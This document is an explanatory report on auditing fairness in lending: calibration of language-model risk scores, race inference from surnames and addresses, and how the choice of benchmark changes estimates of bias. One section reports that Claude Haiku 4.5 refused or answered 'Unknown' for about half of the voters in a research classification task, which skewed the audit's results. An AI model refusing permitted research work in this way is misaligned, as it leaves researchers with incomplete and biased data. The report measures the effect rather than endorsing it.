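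The most direct way to get the missing results is for the bank to lend to some people it would normally refuse. This costs the bank money when they default, and it may leave those borrowers with debts they can't repay. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to limit the cost by working out which missing results would reduce uncertainty most for the money spent.

### How well do language models predict outcomes?

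A census survey is useful for testing predictions because it records people's incomes whether or not a lender would have approved them for a loan. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used American census data to test 17 models with software called folktexts. Each model was given ten characteristics of a person, including race, and asked for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main test covered 160,000 people surveyed in 2018.

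The researchers measured probability calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of people who actually earned that much. GPT-4o mini was off by 24 percentage points on average when they took its probabilities from a multiple-choice answer, but by only 5 when they asked it to state a number. A simple statistical model trained on data from 1.5 million other people was off by 3.

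In pairs where one person earned more than $50,000 and the other earned less, GPT-4o mini's multiple-choice probabilities ranked the higher earner first 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the simple statistical model. A language model can therefore be good at ranking people by their chance of having a high income and still give badly wrong probabilities.

Some models also made different errors for different groups. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 17 points lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 13 points lower. A lender that used these scores with a single cut-off would hold Black applicants to a higher standard, whereas the online lender's errors favoured Black borrowers. But these two models were the worst of the 17, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

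Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond census data. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used the same software on 31 datasets from finance, medicine and other fields. The typical calibration error was about 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model's probabilities were often too high or too low for nearly everyone. With a fixed cut-off, such a model would approve far too many or too few people, even if it ranked them well. Good performance on one prediction task was also a weak predictor of performance on another task from the same dataset.

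Two studies from 2026 compare error rates between groups instead. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a language model that had seen no examples was compared with an ordinary classifier on three standard datasets. The share of positive cases that each system correctly identified differed between men and women as follows:

| Data | Language model | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 points | 10 points |
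| Credit | 19 points | 1 point |
| Reoffending | 15 points | 22 points |

The language model was less even on income and credit but more even on reoffending, so neither type of system was consistently fairer.

In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used Llama models to predict what kind of housing 471 homeless people would get. Without training on local cases, the 70-billion-parameter model was right 23% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing among four options. The rate at which it identified correct cases in each group differed from the overall rate by an average of only 1.2 points. Training raised accuracy to 70% and this difference to 7.1 points. Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes cut the difference to 2.1 points, with accuracy almost unchanged at 69%.

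These differences are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The test set contained only about 70 people, 15% of the clients, and the data contain roughly four men for every woman. Landlords' discrimination may also have affected who got housing. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why a model can't pass every test

Researchers who compare probability calibration may reach a different conclusion from those who compare error rates, even when both calculate correctly. Suppose a model gives every applicant either a 60% or a 10% chance of default, and the bank refuses everyone given a 60% chance. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and their later results are all known.

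| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Given a 60% chance | 200, of whom 120 would default | 600, of whom 360 would default |
| Given a 10% chance | 800, of whom 80 would default | 400, of whom 40 would default |
| Would repay, but refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Would default, but approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The probabilities are exactly right in both groups, yet a person who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A. A refused applicant can therefore correctly object that the system makes more mistakes at the expense of group B, even though the bank can also correctly say that its scores mean the same thing for everyone.

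In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that no model can meet three conditions at once unless the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are that probabilities are well calibrated within each group, that future defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that future repayers also have the same average score in both groups.

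The main step needs only averages. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its future defaulters and y the average score of its future repayers. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the group's overall average score must equal its default rate:

p = px + (1 − p)y

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. Every defaulter then has a score of 100% and every repayer a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

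Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

The theorem explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

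In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) analysed ProPublica's data on a risk assessment tool used in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Because the reoffending rates differed so much, a tool whose scores meant the same for both groups was bound to make errors at different rates. But the reoffending rates come from criminal justice records, which may misstate who reoffends.

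*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) separates the two requirements by applying calibration to the probabilities and equal error rates to the final yes-or-no decisions. The theorem rules out meeting both requirements with a single output, but they can sometimes be met with two. In the invented example, the bank could keep the scores unchanged and approve some group B applicants from the 60% category. Fewer people would be wrongly refused, but more borrowers would default, and using a different rule for each group may be illegal.

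Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, when the data for two groups differ, passing any finite list of fairness checks doesn't guarantee that a model would pass every other check. A lender therefore has to decide which errors matter most for the people affected, and it can't settle that by looking at later results.

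## What if the records do not say who belongs to which group?

Auditors can estimate each person's race from a surname and an address, but mistakes in those estimates can make a gap between groups look less than half its real size, or larger than it is. Classifying more people correctly doesn't reliably fix this. In a 2026 test on North Carolina voters, adding language models' guesses improved the classifications but made estimates of the gaps between Black and white voters less accurate.

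The problem is common because US law generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that regulators relied on inferred race in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender, and that critics said the method exaggerated disparities. The public complaint file omits both names and race, so only someone with the underlying records could infer race this way.

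### Estimating one person's race

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with each surname, and where each racial group lives. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

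Suppose a customer is called Ms Marlow, and 60% of people with the surname Marlow are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 10 of every million white people in the country, 40 of every million Black people and 10 of every million people in other groups.

| Group | Surname share | Residents per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 | 29.3% |
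| Black | 0.35 | 40 | 14.0 | 68.3% |
| Other | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.4% |

Her surname alone suggests that she is white, but her address changes the guess to Black, even though most of her neighbours may be white. In a country with 200 million white and 40 million Black people, her neighbourhood would have 2,000 white residents and 1,600 Black ones. Living there is evidence that she is Black because Black people make up a much larger share of the neighbourhood than of the country.

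BISG assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group, which is only roughly true. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of the census category "Asian", which combines people of Indian, Chinese and other origins who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Still, when they tested BISG on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, the group it rated most likely was correct for about 80% of them.

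### Three gaps from the same records

Suppose a company's records cover 2,000 complaints. For half of the customers, BISG gives a 70% chance of being white and a 30% chance of being Black. For the other half it gives the reverse, and all these probabilities are exactly right. The company gave refunds to 17% of the first half and 13% of the second. An auditor could estimate the racial gap in three ways:

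- **Likeliest group:** Count everyone in the first half as white and everyone in the second as Black. The gap is 17 − 13 = 4 points.
- **Weighting by probability:** Count each customer in the first half as 0.7 of a white customer and 0.3 of a Black one, and the reverse in the second half. The white refund rate is 0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 13 = 15.8% and the Black rate is 14.2%, a gap of 1.6 points.
- **Solving for the rates:** Assume that each race has a single refund rate, whatever the customer's name and address. If the rates are w and b, then 0.7w + 0.3b = 17 and 0.3w + 0.7b = 13. The solution is w = 20% and b = 10%, a gap of 10 points.

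The true gap depends on how the company made its decisions, which the records don't show. If staff responded to race itself, the gap is 10 points. If they responded only to names and addresses, Black and white customers with the same details had the same chance of a refund, and the gap is 1.6 points. Assigning people to their most likely group gives an estimate that is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

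Chen and colleagues prove that weighting gives the right answer, given enough data, if race and the outcome are unrelated among people with the same name and address. For the likeliest-group method, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive a formula that applies within one area if the outcome is unrelated to names among people of the same race:

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

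The error rate e₁ is the share of people labelled white who are Black, and e₂ is the share of people labelled Black who are white. If both are 30%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 4 points.

Real records show both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Assigning applicants to a group when its probability passed a cut-off overstated the gaps in approval, while weighting applicants by their probabilities understated them. In McCartan and colleagues' voter data, Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Assigning each voter to the most likely group gave a gap of 32.5 points, and weighting gave 24.1. Their own method, BIRDiE, a more flexible version of solving for the rates, came much closer, at 48.5 points.

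These errors don't cancel out when an auditor compares a model with people. Suppose the likeliest-group method assigns half the applicants to one group and half to the other. A loan officer who meets the applicants and a model that reads only their names and addresses both approve 17% of the first half and 13% of the second, so the method measures a gap of 4 points for each. But if the officer responds to race itself, the officer's true gap is 10 points and the model's is 1.6.

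Weighting is the natural choice for a model if the race probabilities account for all of the model's input. This is hard to do for a language model, because a complaint letter may contain other clues to the writer's race. BIRDiE's weakness is that it assumes names don't affect decisions about people of the same race in the same place, which is what a paired test with names is meant to check.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

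*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines what happens when an auditor treats inferred race as known in a regression. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed this kind of audit for life insurers in 2023.

The researchers used data on 1.85 million voters who had stated their race and lived in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. They matched each voter to the average monthly price of car insurance for a standard driver of the same age and sex in that ZIP code. They then inferred race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. About 81% of these labels were correct.

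The table gives the extra monthly premium for each group compared with white voters.

| Group | Stated race | If errors only mixed the groups | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their stated race, then compared the groups by inferred race. White voters had the lowest premiums, so those mislabeled as another race pulled that group's average down. Mislabeling alone would shrink the Black–white gap by 36%.

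With the actual premiums, using inferred race overstated the gap by 29%, probably because the errors followed geography. The method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their area, so it labels many Black voters in mostly white ZIP codes as white. If premiums are lower in those ZIP codes, the voters it still labels Black come disproportionately from areas with higher premiums.

After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, inferred race still overstated the Black–white gap by 31% ($2.27, compared with $1.74 by stated race). The Hispanic and Asian gaps were nearly correct after the same adjustment.

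The direction of the error is partly due to the data. These premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so they depend heavily on the same address information that the method uses to infer race. The likeliest-group method tends to exaggerate a gap in such cases, as it did in the invented complaint records. If prices depended directly on race, the method could understate the gap instead.

### Better guesses, worse gaps

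Language models may classify people more accurately than BISG because they can use a person's full name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Gemini 3 Flash identified 83.8% correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The improvement was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 82% and BISG 49%. These scores measure how well a method classifies people, not how well it estimates a gap between groups.

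*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested both on 19,998 North Carolina voters whose records include race, party and age. Of the Black voters, 73.3% were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4% of the white voters, a gap of 52.9 points. The white voters were 4.3 years older on average.

The researchers combined BISG with guesses from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained a simple statistical model on these inputs for half of the voters, used it to produce recalibrated race probabilities for the other half, and then swapped the halves. Finally, they used BIRDiE to estimate the two gaps. In the table, a positive error means the estimated gap was too large.

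| Race probabilities | Voters in the right group | Error in party gap (points) | Error in age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BISG | 74.1% | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Recalibrated BISG | 77.4% | +10.3 | +3.9 |
| Recalibrated, with Haiku | 80.0% | +6.6 | +6.3 |
| Recalibrated, with Gemini | 81.4% | +6.2 | +5.0 |
| Recalibrated, with Qwen | 79.9% | +7.8 | +4.6 |

Gemini's guesses raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%, but the error in the party gap was still three times as large as with the original BISG, and the estimated age gap was more than twice the true one. Recalibration had made both estimates worse before any guesses were added. The models' guesses then reduced the error in the party gap but tended to increase the error in the age gap.

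Accuracy is a poor guide here because it depends only on which group is most likely for each person, while BIRDiE also uses the size of each probability. Suppose BISG had wrongly given the invented customers probabilities of 80% and 20% instead of 70% and 30%. Each customer's most likely group would be the same, so accuracy would not change, but the calculated gap in refund rates would be 6.7 points instead of 10.

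Pipal and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, which was overconfident in the same way. They treated each model's guess as evidence independent of BISG. But the model was given the same surname that BISG used, so the surname counted twice and the probabilities became too extreme. With address-based BISG, this combination underestimated the party gap by 3 to 5 points.

Recalibration should have corrected the double counting, so double counting doesn't explain the errors in the table. First names may be part of the problem. They go in and out of fashion, so they reveal something about age even among people of the same race, which conflicts with BIRDiE's assumption. But first names can't explain why recalibrated BISG did badly on its own, because it used only surnames and addresses. Perhaps errors in the original probabilities offset other errors in BIRDiE, but the study did not establish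 the cause. The study also covered only one state and two outcomes, so the errors could be different for loans or complaints.

Chasalow and colleagues use language models more cautiously. The model's only task is to write lists of names typical of each group. Census data on where the groups live then help turn these lists into probabilities of group membership. Their estimates of gaps were nearly identical to those from ordinary BISG. The method is most useful for countries and ethnic groups that have no official tables of names by race.

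### Who disappears when a model refuses

Models also leave some people unclassified, which changes who is in the sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only about half of the voters. It explicitly refused to label 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%.

Haiku's labels were correct 89.3% of the time, the highest score of any tool in the study, but it got that score by skipping difficult names. Pyethnicity, a conventional name classifier, correctly labelled 90.0% of the voters that Haiku labelled.

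Haiku left half of the voters unlabelled, and the share it labelled varied by race. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of white voters and 25% of Black voters. Black people made up a quarter of the sample, but less than 10% of the labels Haiku assigned were "Black".

An auditor who knew the true group sizes could give the remaining Black voters more weight, but they would still not be representative of all Black voters. The Black voters Haiku labeled "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Leaving them out made Black voters look too young, and Haiku's labels gave an age gap of 10.3 years when the true gap was 4.3. Pipal and colleagues calculate that 4.4 of the 6 extra years came from the missing voters and would have remained even if Haiku had labeled everyone else correctly. They suggest that distinctive first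 names may be more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify.

Filling in the blanks in Haiku's labels with pyethnicity's labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap but increased the error in the party gap. Haiku's labels alone understated the party gap by 19 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26.

The number of refusals also depended on the prompt. In a test on 2,000 voters, Haiku labelled 54% when given a full name but only 31% when the prompt added the voter's county, although the county is useful evidence. Another prompt, which asked about "ethnic or cultural background", left 99% of names without a label. Two auditors who used the same model and records but different prompts could therefore measure the gap among very different sets of people.

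## How do calibration choices change the estimated size of the bias?

Calibration choices can determine whether a model looks fairer than people or many times worse. In one audit of five language models from 2024, the number that treated Black mortgage applicants more unequally than human lenders did ranges from zero to five, depending on which estimate of the lenders' racial gap is the benchmark. The result also depends on whether the comparison is a ratio or a difference, how many applicants the model approves, and what the prompt says about them.

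### Five models and several human gaps

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models what interest rate to offer mortgage applicants. They invented 197 applicants whose incomes, debts, loan sizes and credit scores resemble those in real applications to banks in one Federal Reserve district. Each model set a rate for every application twice, with a different signal of race each time. In the version closest to real lending, the prompt included the applicant's finances and only implied race, by naming either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students identify as Black.

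All five models produced higher average rates for the Howard versions. The gap was 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for Llama 3.1 70B, 12 for both Command R and Command R+, 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 for Mistral 7B.

Cook and Kazinnik took their human benchmark from Popick's *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* (2022), which analyses confidential American mortgage records from 2020. Black borrowers with conventional home-purchase loans paid 13.1 basis points more than white borrowers. The gap fell to 6.1 basis points after Popick accounted for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, location, type of lender, and the fees that borrowers can trade against a lower rate.

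Cook and Kazinnik give the adjusted gap as 6.5 instead of 6.1. In Popick's paper, 6.5 is the raw gap between Hispanic and white borrowers on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), so it describes a different group and product. This slip doesn't change how many models exceed the benchmark, but a second one does. They write that three of the five models exceed 13.1 basis points, but only one does in their own results.

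They also cite a much smaller human gap from *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024), which describes differences in cost as "nearly zero". *Essays on Banking and Inequality* (Hurtado, 2024) reports a raw gap of 30.5 basis points between Black and white borrowers, but a gap of only 0.5 between similar borrowers in the same neighbourhood with the same bank and loan officer.

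| Gap between Black and white borrowers | Basis points | Models with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hurtado, most types of mortgage, raw | 30.5 | none |
| Popick, conventional purchase, raw | 13.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Popick, conventional purchase, adjusted | 6.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Popick, FHA purchase, adjusted | 2.6 | 4 of 5 |
| Hurtado, most types of mortgage, adjusted | 0.5 | 5 of 5 |

The raw gaps are poor benchmarks here because the two versions of each test application have identical finances. A raw gap is not a safe upper limit either, because adjustment can widen it. For Hispanic borrowers with conventional purchase loans, Popick's adjustment raised the gap from 2.7 to 6.4 basis points.

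The remaining choice, between 6.1 and 0.5, depends on what the model would replace. For a bank replacing its own loan officers, the relevant comparison is the gap among its own customers, so Hurtado's within-bank estimate is the better guide. If most lenders adopted the same model, it would also replace the differences between lenders, some of which Popick's estimate includes. Popick chose not to limit comparisons to borrowers at the same lender because doing so might hide discretionary pricing.

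Neither figure is a perfect match. Hurtado's cost measure includes upfront fees, while the models produced only an interest rate. Fees matter to borrowers, and Popick estimates that Black borrowers paid about $1,583 more in interest and fees on a $200,000 conventional purchase loan. The two studies also cover different years and loans, and Popick warns that the remaining gaps could reflect facts missing from the records, such as job stability.

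### Ratio or difference?

Let m be the model's gap and h the human gap. An auditor can report the ratio, m ÷ h, or the difference, m − h. For a model with a gap of 12 basis points, such as Command R, the two measures look like this:

| Human gap | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 6.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 11.5 |

Describing the model in the last row as "twenty-four times as biased as human lenders" would be correct but misleading, because switching to the smaller human benchmark multiplies the ratio by twelve but only roughly doubles the extra cost to a Black borrower. On the test's average loan of $285,000, the model's gap of 12 basis points costs about $342 in the first year. The human gap costs about $174 at 6.1 basis points and $14 at 0.5. The model's extra cost compared with human lenders is therefore about $168 with the larger benchmark and $328 with the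 smaller one.

When the benchmark is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. Hurtado also estimated the gap separately for loans with and without automated underwriting software, in both cases with a non-minority loan officer who had not observed the borrower's race. With the software, Black borrowers paid 1.4 basis points more than similar white borrowers, and using that figure as the benchmark would reduce the ratio from 24 to 9. Without the software, they paid an estimated 6.3 basis points less, which would make the ratio −1.9, a value with no useful meaning. Subtracting the benchmark instead of dividing by it would give a difference of 18.3 basis points, which still makes sense.

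The margins of error for both the difference and the ratio should account for uncertainty in the model's gap and in the benchmark. If the two estimates are independent, with standard errors s and t, the standard error of the difference is √(s² + t²). Suppose the model's gap is 12 with a standard error of 2, and the human gap is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is 11.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.5 to 15.5. The ratio's interval has no upper limit because the human gap could be zero. The data are consistent with any ratio above about 9 and with some negative ratios.

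Cook and Kazinnik don't report standard errors for their gaps, but their other figures imply a minimum for Llama 3.1 70B, the only model whose average gap (16 basis points) exceeded the raw human gap (13.1). The model quoted different rates in only 28 of the 197 pairs, so the gap in those 28 averaged about 113 basis points. The standard error would be smallest if all 28 gaps were equal, in which case it would be 2.8 basis points. The 95% interval therefore covers at least the range from 10.5 to 21.5, which includes the human gap, so the model's true gap may not be larger than the human one.

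### Comparing similar applicants

Lenders' denial gaps vary with the applicant's credit score, so a fair benchmark should have the same mix of scores as the test. Popick found an adjusted denial gap of 1.9 percentage points for conventional purchase loans overall. The gap was 4.8 points for applicants with scores from 620 to 659, 2.5 points for those from 700 to 739, and 1.3 points for those at 740 or above.

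Bowen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790 in equal numbers. Averaging Popick's gaps for those three score bands gives a matched benchmark of 2.9 points. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap when race was stated was 8.5 points, which is 4.5 times Popick's overall gap but only 3 times the matched benchmark. The matched benchmark is higher than the overall gap because the test had a larger share of weak applications than the market does, and lenders' approval gaps are also larger for weak applications.

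The same correction hardly affects Cook and Kazinnik's comparison. If their applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread they report, weighting Popick's interest-rate gaps to match gives about 5.9 basis points instead of 6.1. An auditor can't know in advance whether the mix of applicants will matter, but can check in a few minutes when the benchmark study reports results by credit score.

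Estimates of the denial gap also vary across studies, though less than estimates of the interest-rate gap. The adjusted gap is 1.2 points in Hurtado's data and 2.9 in Ky and Lim's study. GPT-4 Turbo's gap is 7 times the smaller estimate and 3 times the larger one.

### The same gap at a different base rate

The meaning of a gap in yes-or-no decisions also depends on how often the model decides yes. In Priest's complaint experiment, GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school writing styles was 0.47 percentage points. The model awarded money for 8.6% of letters, so the rates for the two styles were about 8.8% and 8.4%, and the adverse impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) was 0.947. The prompt gave 2.6% as the share of cases in which companies pay, so the model awarded money more than three times as often.

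What would happen if the model paid out that rarely? The experiment can't answer this, so any figure rests on an assumption about how the bias works:

| Assumption | Gap at a 2.6% base rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in percentage points stays the same | 0.47 points | 0.83 |
| The ratio stays the same | 0.14 points | 0.95 |
| Style shifts an underlying bell-curved score by a fixed amount | 0.18 points | 0.93 |

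The first row treats 2.6% as the average of the two groups' rates. If it is instead the favoured group's rate, the ratio is 0.82. The first row also gives the most alarming result, and there is no particular reason to prefer it. A stricter model pays out on fewer borderline complaints, so the gap in percentage points would probably shrink somewhat. But if the gap did stay the same, its confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.83 points would correspond to ratios from about 0.97 down to 0.72, and it would no longer be clear that the bias is small.

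A hypothetical example illustrates how much the base rate alone can change the estimated size of the bias. A lender uses a model to score every application, and the scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread. Bias lowers group B's curve by a fifth of a standard deviation relative to group A's. The lender then chooses a cut-off score. The last column gives group B's rejection rate divided by group A's.

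| Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in points | Adverse impact ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 4.0 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The bias in the scores is the same in every row. A lender that approves almost everyone shows almost no approval gap, because hardly any applicants are close enough to the cut-off for the bias to change their result. The Llama models in Bowen's audit fit this pattern. They approved nearly all applicants of both races but still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. If such a lender later tightened its standards, a bias that an audit had missed could affect many more people.

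### The four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio gets much of its authority from a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines from 1978. Under this rule, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below 0.80 and would prompt a closer look.

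The rule is only a screening test. Priest notes that smaller differences can also count as adverse impact under the guidelines, and that critics object to using the rule as a general test of fairness. The rule also ignores sample size. If an employer hires four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1.

The base rate is a bigger problem for comparisons between models and people. With the same biased scores, the invented lender passes the rule at a 50% approval rate but fails it at 10%. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts good outcomes or bad ones. In the top row, approval rates look almost equal, but group B's applicants are 1.7 times as likely to be rejected.

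Other common thresholds have the opposite weakness at low base rates. Priest also tests whether each gap is below 1 percentage point, and whether a measure called Cohen's h is below 0.2. For two rates p and q, it is

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q

Cohen's h gives more weight to a given gap in points near 0% and 100%, where the gap is proportionally larger, but serious disparities can still produce a low h. If a company paid 2.6% of one group's complaints, the other group's rate would have to fall to about 0.4% before h reached 0.2, making that group about 85% less likely to get money. Rates of 2.6% and 1.7% would fall within the 1-point limit, even though their adverse impact ratio is 0.65.

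Priest uses these limits only to describe the size of the gaps, but the description depends on the limit chosen. In the pooled data, GPT-4o-mini's adverse impact ratio between high-status and low-status styles is 0.917. That meets the 0.80 limit, but Priest reports that it fails a stricter test requiring the ratio to be reliably above 0.90.

### Setting the model to a real approval rate

An auditor can set the model's approval rate to the real-world rate instead of guessing how the gap would change with the base rate. This is simple if the model gives each case a score. For example, if companies pay 2.6% of complaints, the auditor sorts the cases by score, approves the top 2.6% and measures the gap in the resulting approvals and rejections.

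Much of Jev's apparent advantage over the GPT models came from paying out less often, and it shrank when Priest matched Jev's payout rate to theirs instead of the companies'. When Jev chose its most likely remedy, it paid on 6.6% of letters, and two versions of a complaint got different monetary decisions 2.5% of the time. At GPT-4o-mini's payout rate of 8.6%, Jev's decisions differed 3.3% of the time. The remaining difference from GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% could be due to chance.

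The handling of tied scores at the cut-off can also affect the estimate. Jev's probabilities have two decimal places, so many letters have the same score. Approving all the letters tied at the cut-off gave a payout rate of 9.0%, so Priest chose among them at random to get exactly 8.6%. This changed Jev's group gaps by at most 0.08 percentage points, which is small, but the gaps themselves were all below half a point.

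Nobody has run the test at the companies' rate of 2.6%. At that rate, only about 26 in every 1,000 complaints would get money, so any estimate of the gap would be very imprecise. An auditor would need many more complaints than Priest's 1,000.

Models that return only "yes" or "no" have no cut-off to adjust. An auditor could ask for a probability or a ranking, but that changes the task, so the gap between groups may differ from the gap in the decisions the model would make in use. Stating the real rate in the prompt is not a reliable substitute, because the GPT models paid out at three or four times the rate they were given.

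### What the prompt says about the applicant

Cook and Kazinnik's audit also shows how much the internal disparity can change before any comparison with a benchmark. They ran four versions, which either stated race or implied it through the university, and gave either the credit score alone or fuller finances. The table shows the average extra interest the model charged Black applicants, in basis points. A negative number means it charged them less.

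| Model | Score only, race stated | Score only, race implied | Full finances, race stated | Full finances, race implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 1 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | −13 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

When prompts included full finances, implying race instead of stating it narrowed the gap for every model. The average for the five models fell from 18 basis points to 9. GPT-4 Turbo's gaps also shrank when Bowen and colleagues replaced race labels with names. But when prompts included only a credit score, implying race widened the gap for Mistral 7B and Command R+.

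Fuller applications narrowed the gap for some models, most clearly Llama 3.1 8B, but widened it for Llama 3.1 70B, from 13 to 32 basis points with race stated and from 1 to 16 with race implied. Cook and Kazinnik conclude that fuller applications narrow the gap, which would make sense if the models used race as a clue to missing financial information. That explanation can't account for the wider gap in Llama 3.1 70B.

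The university is also an imperfect signal of race. BYU belongs to a church and is in Utah, so a model might respond to religion or region as well. Cook and Kazinnik found that the two universities' names produce opposite patterns in the part of the models' internal activity linked to race. This suggests that the models associate the universities with race, but they could still be responding to other things about them.

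Cook and Kazinnik compare the score-only results with Popick's raw gap of 13.1 basis points, presumably because neither accounts for debts or income. But the raw gap also isn't adjusted for credit score, which the score-only test holds fixed. A proper benchmark would adjust for the credit score and nothing else.

Averaging across models can hide the size of their gaps. In the score-only test with race stated, the five gaps average 1 basis point because Command R's large discount for Black applicants offsets the other models' penalties. The average absolute gap is about 40 basis points.

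A small change to the assigned role can affect the estimated bias more than the choice between raw and adjusted benchmarks. When Command R+ was described in the prompt as a loan officer and given the applicant's race and full finances, it charged Black applicants 16 basis points more, which is 2.6 times Popick's adjusted gap for human lenders. The gap was 69 basis points, or 11 times Popick's, when the role was a white loan officer, and 12 basis points, or twice Popick's, when it was a Black loan officer.

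Even the direction of the bias can depend on which decision the auditor examines. Given only an applicant's credit score and stated race, Mistral 7B quoted higher interest rates to Black applicants with scores below 600 than to white applicants with the same scores, but it was also more confident about approving the Black applicants.

### Reducing the gap inside the model

Calibration also affects whether an attempt to reduce bias looks successful. Cook and Kazinnik changed the models' internal activity, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, but to reduce the racial gap. They compared each model's activity for pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "Black" or "white" and found the main pattern the differences share, called a control vector. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that pattern while the model processed one group's applications, choosing the multiple that brought the two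 groups' interest rates closest together.

The measure of success was the mean absolute gap, which averages the size of the difference in each pair and ignores its direction. It can be much larger than the average gap. With full finances and implied race, Command R's average gap was 12 basis points, but its mean absolute gap was 22, because it sometimes charged the Black version less. Market records can't be used as a benchmark for the absolute measure, since a lender never prices the same loan for both a Black borrower and a white one.

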